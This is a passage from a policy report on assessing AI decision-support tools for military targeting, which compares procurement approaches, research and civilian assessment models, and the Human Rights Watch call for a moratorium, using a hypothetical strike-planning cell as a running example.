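The January memorandum's demand for "any lawful use" of suppliers' models led to the dispute with Anthropic, whose terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The Pentagon replied that the law and the government, not a supplier, should set limits on military operations. When Anthropic refused to lift these restrictions, Hegseth moved to designate it a supply-chain risk. In March a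 federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case continued.

The Pentagon has a point about accountability, because voters can remove a government but not a company's board. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a supplier who might object halfway through. Anthropic's point is that a developer may understand its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does. *AI in defence*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, uses a fictional case to show how supplier limits, fast procurement and operational need can conflict under ordinary commercial terms.

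Neither of Anthropic's limits would have restricted the hypothetical cell. A person formally approves each strike, so the cell's software is not a fully autonomous weapon, however little the reviewers check. A limit that protected human control there would have to cover reviewers, time and independent evidence, none of which a model developer can see from outside. The dispute was about who may refuse certain uses, and it did not settle whether people are in control of the permitted uses.

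### Britain's targeting plans

Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review promised a "digital targeting web" by 2027, with more than £1 billion in funding. The web would connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces, so that a drone could find a target and a ship or an artillery battery could strike it. AI would help find targets and suggest ways of attacking them.

Responsibility for these plans has changed hands repeatedly. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) reports that over the summer the long-delayed Defence Investment Plan came out, Britain had three defence secretaries, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new government has since committed even more strongly to its AI ambitions. This turnover matters when a minister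 personally accepts a risk, because a successor may never have read the file.

Critics object to the plans and to how little the public can learn about them. Overton (2026) writes in *Britain's military AI revolution*, for the charity Action on Armed Violence, that secrecy, reliance on contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. In November, Overton (2026) also criticised the ministry in *Autonomous military targeting* for failing to record civilian harm. For years Britain acknowledged only one civilian death from its air strikes against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. A ministry that finds almost no errors in its past strikes has few known errors to include in a trial, and no baseline for judging whether AI makes errors more or less common.

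The trade association techUK (2026) also criticised British oversight in May, calling it "fragmented" and warning of a growing gap between capability and control. Suppliers have a commercial interest in one clear set of rules, but the description fits the ministry's own account of seventeen organisations at different stages.

The ministry has since added an AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells. It compares suppliers' models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, all of which are properties of the model. Its new handbook for practitioners comes closer to testing the crew. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the handbook sorts roles into business, technical and user groups and stresses that all of them should be represented, so that tests reflect operational as well as technical perspectives.

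### The case for buying quickly

Military procurement has traditionally suited hardware. Goussac and Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), give the example of the F-35 fighter, which the US Air Force conceived in the mid-1990s and first received in 2011. Palantir and Anduril told British MPs that AI companies measure product timelines in weeks or months. Britain has responded with a three-month fast-track procurement process for software and AI, open since April 2026. Contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*.

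The case for speed is serious. Ukraine's experience suggests that an adversary can cancel out an advantage in AI within months, so a force that spends years on assessment may get a thoroughly tested system that no longer works. Meanwhile, soldiers die because they don't have it. Delay also keeps the old method in use, and nobody may have measured how many wrong targets it produces. Frequent small releases can improve safety, because users find faults that nobody in an office would have thought of. The Army says in the ministry's report that governance "should not be overly bureaucratic".

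The usual reply is that faults cost more to fix the later someone finds them, but the evidence for this is mixed. Goussac and Boulanin recommend writing responsible AI principles into the requirements before tenders go out, to avoid "costly retrofitting", but give no figures. Software engineers often repeat an estimate by Barry Boehm and Victor Basili that a fault can cost 100 times as much to fix after delivery as before it, though the multiple is far lower for small projects. When Tim Menzies and colleagues examined 171 software projects in 2017, they found no consistent sign that delayed faults took longer to resolve. Changing a threshold in the invented cell may well take an afternoon, whether before or after deployment.

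In targeting, the greater harm from discovering a flaw late comes from the strikes that happen before it is found. Suppose the invented cell's present method leads to 4 wrong approvals a shift. For the same number of strikes, the new system would lead to 2.4 if it is sound and 7.2 if the map shares the faulty database. A trial that would find this flaw takes ten shifts. Skipping it avoids 16 wrong approvals if the system is sound, but adds 320 if the system is flawed and the flaw goes unnoticed for 100 shifts. On these figures, skipping the trial makes sense only if the chance of such a flaw is below about 5 percent. The argument for speed is stronger if the enemy is advancing, because each day of delay then also leads to deaths.

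### Fitting assessment into a faster process

Much of the conflict can be avoided because the trials are short and the slower work can be done in advance. Even a long seeded-error trial of 25 shifts takes under two weeks at two shifts a day. That is short compared with 6.5 years and fits into three months. It is harder to fit into the Pentagon's 30 days, since it would take up about 40 percent of that time for every new model. Building the test set takes longer, but a ministry can do this before choosing a supplier and then reuse much of the set.

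A ministry can also award a contract quickly without deploying the system quickly, provided that the contract lets it refuse the system after testing it with a real crew. Goussac and Boulanin regard the contract as a critical opportunity because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove. They want states to publish concrete expectations, such as acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds and testing protocols. For the invented cell, the contract could require a log of every nomination and dropped detection, a last-confirmed date beside each building's use, a way for reviewers to place a hold, and notice before any change of model. These features are hard to obtain later if the supplier has not agreed to provide them.

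Buying in stages can also help. Goussac and Boulanin argue that iterative procurement can clarify responsibility if there is accountability at each decision point. The cell might first receive the software for vehicles only, limited to 10 nominations an hour, and be allowed to add buildings and work faster after passing further trials. Users would have something useful within weeks, and a commander would have to sign for each extension. However, the temporary limits could become a formality once a war starts and superiors want more targets.

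Cutting buying time from years to months does little good if a ministry does not hire enough assessors to keep up. Suppose a team needs six weeks to assess each system and 20 arrive in a year. That is 120 weeks of work, more than twice what the team can do in a year, so it will either skip steps or become the new bottleneck. The British Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) notes that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets have to cover training, skills and technical assurance.

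## Assessment models from researchers and from civilian regulation

None of the official models prescribes a specific analysis of workload, reliance on advice or the ability to stop. Researchers and civilian regulators have built their own models, some of which cover part of what the official ones leave out.

### The AutoPractices toolkit

The AutoPractices Project, which supplied the definition behind the working test of control, drew its toolkit from 49 contributors with technical, military, legal and political backgrounds. It surveyed and interviewed them, ran workshops and asked them to review the drafts. The result is a set of 54 practices, most of them grouped by stage in a system's life. The nine stages come from a 2024 framework by a research group at the IEEE Standards Association, which writes technical standards for engineers:

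1. before development
2. research and development
3. procurement
4. testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV)
5. training and fitting the system to its users
6. political and strategic considerations
7. command and control at the operational level
8. tactical use
9. review, reuse or retirement

The stages can overlap, and testing continues through all of them. For an assessor, the framework's main benefit is that it continues after delivery. Stages seven and eight concern the commanders and operators who receive the system, whom the ministries' models mostly leave out.

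The project labels each practice with the capacities it supports. By these labels, 42 practices help people understand a system, 41 help them deliberate and only 27 help them act. None of the seven training-stage practices is labelled as helping people act, even though one covers training operators to use the means of intervention. The labels are therefore a rough guide, and a command that used them to choose its training could easily leave out drills in stopping a strike.

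The testing stage contains eight practices, several of which concern the user more than the software. Testers should examine how well users understand the interface and check that users have all the information they need for a lawful decision. The hypothetical strike-planning cell would fail that check, because its reviewers' map draws on the same database as the nominations. The project also recommends that testers involve lawyers, ethicists and operators.

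Another practice is to use precise metrics in varied scenarios instead of a checklist. The toolkit warns of legal and ethical frameworks that staff have "instrumentalised in support of delivery" by ticking boxes so that a project can move on. In the invented cell, a working radio would be enough to satisfy a checklist item on whether the crew can cancel an approved strike. A metric would instead measure the share of strikes the crew cancelled within ten minutes, which might be 40 percent. The project does not supply the metrics or the pass marks, so the assessor has to choose them.

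Independent experts should audit the system continuously, and governments should run their own tests without placing too much trust in a supplier's claims. Governments can consider results from a supplier or an ally, but should not rely on them alone. For example, the cell's supplier could truthfully report 95 percent accuracy from its own tests, but that figure would fall if converted buildings made up more of the nominations. An ally's results are also limited because they come from tests with a different crew.

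However, independent auditors may be hard to find. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) examines what limits the supply of and demand for such services. According to techUK's summary, the obstacles to supply include skills gaps, unclear regulatory guidance and unequal access to information. CSIS recommends that British defence buyers build up their own skills and testing capacity. Until they do, a command could borrow assessors from another command that has no stake in the project, though the assessors would still need access to the supplier's data.

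The remaining testing practices cover choosing suitable data, recording the conditions in which the system performs worst, and retesting after updates. The project adds that testing may lead to a decision not to deploy.

All 54 practices are based on the contributors' experience and judgement. The project did not compare crews that followed the practices with crews that did not, so the toolkit is better evidence of which practices experts consider important than of which ones work.

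### The Global Commission's "Responsible by Design"

The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) in 2023. It had a chair and 17 commissioners, including Missy Cummings, Michael Horowitz and Kenneth Payne, whose experiments on workload, automation bias and escalation are directly relevant to targeting. GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) adopts the same nine stages and adds five activities that should continue throughout: checking legal and ethical requirements, recording who is responsible for what, preparing the people involved, testing, and assessing risk. These activities should be continuous because users often cannot fix flaws that developers leave in a system.

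Much of the report is meant for governments, but some of its recommendations are useful to an assessor. The commission recommends a formal map of roles across the system's life, which would show that nobody in the invented cell owns the shared database. It also recommends an audit trail that records the points where people intervened, along with the software's settings, updates and outputs, and secure channels for operators to report misuse or malfunction.

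The paper's most original suggestion concerns "defeaters", which are signals from the system, or evidence from outside it, that give an operator grounds to question or override an output. One example is a note that nobody has confirmed a building's use for seven years. In a seeded-error trial, the assessor could record whether each wrong nomination came with a visible defeater. If reviewers miss errors despite a clear warning, they probably need more time or better training. If the screen showed no warning, training will do little and the cell needs another source of information.

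GC REAIM also wants states to conduct structured evaluations before deployment, because a weapons review alone may not be enough when companies develop so much of the technology. It mentions "human readiness levels", a scale for judging whether a system is ready for people to use, alongside the usual measures of technical maturity. But the commission does not specify what level a targeting system must reach. It also calls for AI to be tested as rigorously as other safety-critical systems, again without specifying a threshold.

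### System cards

An assessor needs facts that only the supplier has, and a system card is a form for obtaining them. *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), from CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, contains a system card template for security agencies that buy AI from industry. The supplier and the customer use it to document the system's legal compliance, supply chain, performance, security and ethics. CETaS (2024) explains in a separate policy brief that when a contractor develops the system, the customer sees less of the process and may receive a system that does not meet its requirements.

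In 2025 the Turing Institute published a system card template for defence in *Defence AI Assurance*, a report by Anna Knack and colleagues. The AutoPractices Project cites the template as an aid to defining a system's expected and permitted uses in advance. The Ministry of Defence has also given British staff a model card template and sets of assurance questions to use with JSP 936.

If a card required the invented cell's supplier to state where its data on building use came from, the assessor could discover the shared database by reading one page, before organising a trial. Later assessors can also compare an updated version with the card.

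A supplier can fill in every field of a model card or data sheet and still be wrong, so the assessor should ask for the evidence behind each entry and retest the important ones. GC REAIM considers civilian model cards and data sheets insufficient for military use, because an enemy will try to deceive the system and much of the information is secret. It adds that commanders need qualified people at hand to explain the technical content. A reviewer with 15 minutes for each nomination will not consult a long document about the detector's weaknesses, so the screen must show the most important weaknesses.

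### CNA's list of 565 questions

Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, tried to make ethical principles specific enough to put in a contract. They work at the Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), and the US Navy sponsored their study. They extracted 4,641 concerns from almost 200 documents, including some by groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. After removing duplicates and concerns that nobody could measure or test, they were left with 565 "risk elements" in 13 categories, such as command and control, audit logs and human-machine teaming.

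Each element is a question, usually with a yes or no answer. Several apply directly to decision support:

- Will people who rely on the system lose the skills they need to replace it?
- Are the rates of false positives and false negatives known, and below a limit that somebody set beforehand?
- Did the buyer use a waiver or a fast-track procedure to skip or delay testing?
- Can inspectors see the supplier's marketing claims?
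- Did an independent third party witness the operational tests?

A buyer can turn a question into a contract term by replacing "can the system" with "the system shall". American procurement distinguishes between a threshold, which the supplier must meet, and an objective, which is desirable. For the invented cell, the threshold could be an error rate below 10 percent for converted buildings, and the objective a rate below 3 percent. The present software, with an error rate of 30 percent, would fail. A supplier could show with 95 percent confidence that its software meets the threshold by running 29 test cases with no errors, or more cases with a few errors. Stumborg and colleagues point out that if a buyer relaxes a threshold to save money, the risk passes to the commander who receives the system.

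The 565 questions are deliberately unranked because their importance depends on the mission, so the assessor has to do much of the selection. Answering all of them at ten minutes each would take about 94 hours, and many concern vehicles or weapons that act alone. A contract also binds only the supplier, so it can require a button for placing a hold but can't require the commander to put six reviewers on every shift.

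Stumborg and colleagues do not choose between "appropriate" human judgement and "meaningful" human control because, they write, "We cannot measure appropriateness or meaningfulness." This is a fair criticism of both phrases. But they assume that when a person approves a system's choice, that person has made the decision and the machine was only an aid. The approval may settle who is accountable, but it does not show that the person controlled the decision. An assessor should use Stumborg and colleagues' questions to find what to test, and then measure what the crew does.

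### Canada's scores and duties

Canada's federal government requires its departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make or support administrative decisions, such as who receives a benefit. It is a long questionnaire with two kinds of question. Some add up to a raw impact score, and others award points for safeguards. If the safeguards earn at least 80 percent of the available points, the department may reduce the raw score by 15 percent. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines one of four levels:

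| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible and short-term | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person makes the final decision | The department's most senior official |
| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | A person makes the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

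Other duties also grow with the level. Expert review starts at level II, and the requirements for training and for explaining decisions become stricter.

For targeting, the most useful part of the Canadian model is that a system's score determines which duties apply. Under the official military models, a team can identify a serious risk and still argue about what has to happen next. The Canadian model's limit on credit for safeguards is also sensible, because a system with the maximum score stays at level IV however many safeguards its owners list.

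Copying the arithmetic would be a mistake, though. Suppose a military questionnaire gave 20 of its 100 points to the danger to life. A targeting system that received all 20, and half of the other 80, would score 60 and be rated level III. Assigning the top level to any system whose wrong output can put a civilian on a target list would avoid this. The credit for safeguards has the same weakness as the residual-risk rating in JSP 936. A system's score could drop from 80 percent to 68, and so from level IV to level III, because its owners listed human review as a safeguard without measuring how many errors the reviewers catch.

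Canada's requirement for the highest levels also needs changing. It calls for a person to make the final decision, which the hypothetical cell does from its first day. For targeting, the top level would have to require specific results. The crew might have to show that it accepts less than 5 percent of seeded errors at its highest planned workload and can cancel a stated share of approved strikes in time. A tool that only transcribes intercepted calls could have lighter requirements, such as an accuracy test for each language.

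### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Article 27 gives the deployer the task of assessing the effects on fundamental rights. It covers public bodies, and private companies in certain roles, that plan to use most types of system the Act classes as high-risk. Before the first use, a deployer has to describe:

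- the process in which it will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what it will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints.

The deployer must update the assessment when any of this changes and report the results to a supervisory authority. Article 2 exempts systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so no European command has to meet these requirements for a targeting system.

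A defence ministry could still adopt the idea of making the deployer responsible. The commander of the hypothetical cell would have to record that six reviewers handle 20 nominations an hour, and update the record before the rate rose to 40. The commander would also know more than any project team about who lives near the likely targets.

But Article 27 requires only a description of human oversight. "Six trained reviewers check every nomination" would be a complete answer, even though it doesn't show whether the reviewers catch any errors. The Act is more demanding elsewhere. For example, two people must normally verify a match from certain biometric identification systems separately before anyone acts on it. This guards well against one person's carelessness, but not against errors from an outdated map that both people use.

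### What transfers to targeting

Military commands could easily adopt the civilian practice of naming someone responsible for an assessment. In Canada, that person is a senior official in the department that uses the system. A command could name an officer who has the authority to refuse the system. The responsibility should be attached to the officer's post as well as to the officer, because officers move on every few years and the risk remains.

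Militaries could adopt civilian publication rules only in part. Canadian departments must post their assessment results on a public website. If a command disclosed that its software performs badly in fog, or that it checks only records older than five years, an enemy would know when to move and where to hide. A ministry could still publish its method, how many systems it assessed and how many it refused, and let a legislative committee or a security-cleared inspector read the rest. Civilian law already has a similar arrangement, since the AI Act puts police and border-control systems in a non-public section of the EU's register.

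Consultation is harder still. A benefits agency can ask claimants what they think of a new system, but a command cannot ask the people who live beside a target without warning the enemy. It can consult others beforehand, including aid organisations, people who have left the area and survivors of earlier strikes, who may know that clinics move into empty barracks or that families gather in certain buildings at night. None of them can consent on behalf of the people at risk, and nobody should present these conversations as consent.

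The lack of complaints may matter even more. Someone wrongly refused a benefit will often object, so the agency learns of many errors without looking for them. People killed in a wrong strike cannot object, and survivors may have no way to reach the command. A targeting cell therefore has to look for its errors, using seeded nominations before deployment and investigations afterwards. A command that used the civilian forms without this extra work would hear of few mistakes and might conclude that mistakes were rare.

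### The call for a moratorium

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in Geneva in June, calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The organisation joins Stop Killer Robots, a campaign of more than 300 groups that it co-founded, in this demand. The moratorium would last until states guarantee, among other things, that:

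- systems do not rely on unreliable data or on data that someone gathered in violation of human rights;
- the speed and scale of operations stay within what users can mentally handle;
- life-and-death decisions do not become automatic in practice;
- all systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

The argument starts from legal rules, such as precautions in attack, that depend on an attacker being able to foresee how a weapon or method will perform. Engineers can rarely prove how an AI system will behave, so they rely on simulations and trials, which give only a partial picture. If the system is opaque, the cause of a failure is also hard to find. Armed forces are putting systems into use faster than anyone can test them. Human Rights Watch concludes that withdrawing a faulty system after deployment is not enough, because its first errors harm people. It adds that commanders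 cannot use time pressure as an excuse if they created it by choosing a faster system.

The briefing claims that current assessments cannot justify current uses, but it also asks states to develop common practices for testing, legal review and audits.

One reply is that doing without a system also has risks, as Stumborg and colleagues note. People using old maps bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without AI, and a moratorium would leave such methods in place. This reply is persuasive only if someone has measured the old method's errors, both in total and per target.

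Evaluators can also test a system they cannot explain. A seeded-error trial measures how many wrong nominations a crew accepts, even if no one knows why the software made them. This weakens the argument from opacity, but only for the kinds of error included in the trial. Human Rights Watch is right that the measured rate may not hold under new conditions or against new kinds of deception.

A broad moratorium could also remove AI tools that protect civilians, such as software that compares target records with public maps and flags a possible school. If a command strikes only the targets this software leaves unflagged, the software has arguably become part of the basis for targeting. A narrower moratorium could cover software that nominates people or places as targets and allow software that can only flag doubts about a target.

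Officers might also object that a rival could continue in secret, since the software inside a foreign headquarters is hard to inspect. That is a serious military disadvantage, but it does not refute the legal argument, because a state's duty to take precautions does not depend on whether its enemy takes them.

Like most assessment models, the conditions for ending the moratorium contain no thresholds. Depending on how strictly "explainable" is read, they could rule out large neural networks permanently or allow nearly every system. A command that refuses to use a system until its crew has passed set trials is already imposing a small moratorium. The practical dispute is about systems already in service. An assessor might let them keep running during testing, whereas Human Rights Watch would stop them first. If a system nominates targets and nobody can produce a measured rate of wrong approvals,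 stopping it is more defensible unless the alternative is clearly worse.

### The models compared

The table scores each subject on the same scale as the comparison of official models, from 0 if the text omits it to 2 if the text includes instructions to analyse it in a specific way. The table excludes system cards because they record findings but do not specify which tests to run.

The AutoPractices toolkit gets a 2 for the ability to stop because it includes an instruction for testers to try out the means of intervention. CNA's list also gets a 2 because it has a whole category on keeping, losing and regaining command of a system. The two civilian models get a 0 for escalation because accidentally starting a war is not a risk for civilian bodies such as benefits agencies.

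No model scores a 2 on workload, reliance on advice or escalation risk. A command can take contract terms from CNA, duties from Canada and tests of intervention from AutoPractices, but it will have to add the workload trial, the seeded-error trial and the crisis games itself.

| Model | Division of tasks | Workload | Reliance on advice | Failure modes | Escalation risk | Authority and ability to stop |
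|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US toolkit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| UK JSP 936 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Australian method | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| NATO principles | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| AutoPractices Project | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| GC REAIM | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| CNA list (Stumborg and colleagues) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Canada's assessment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
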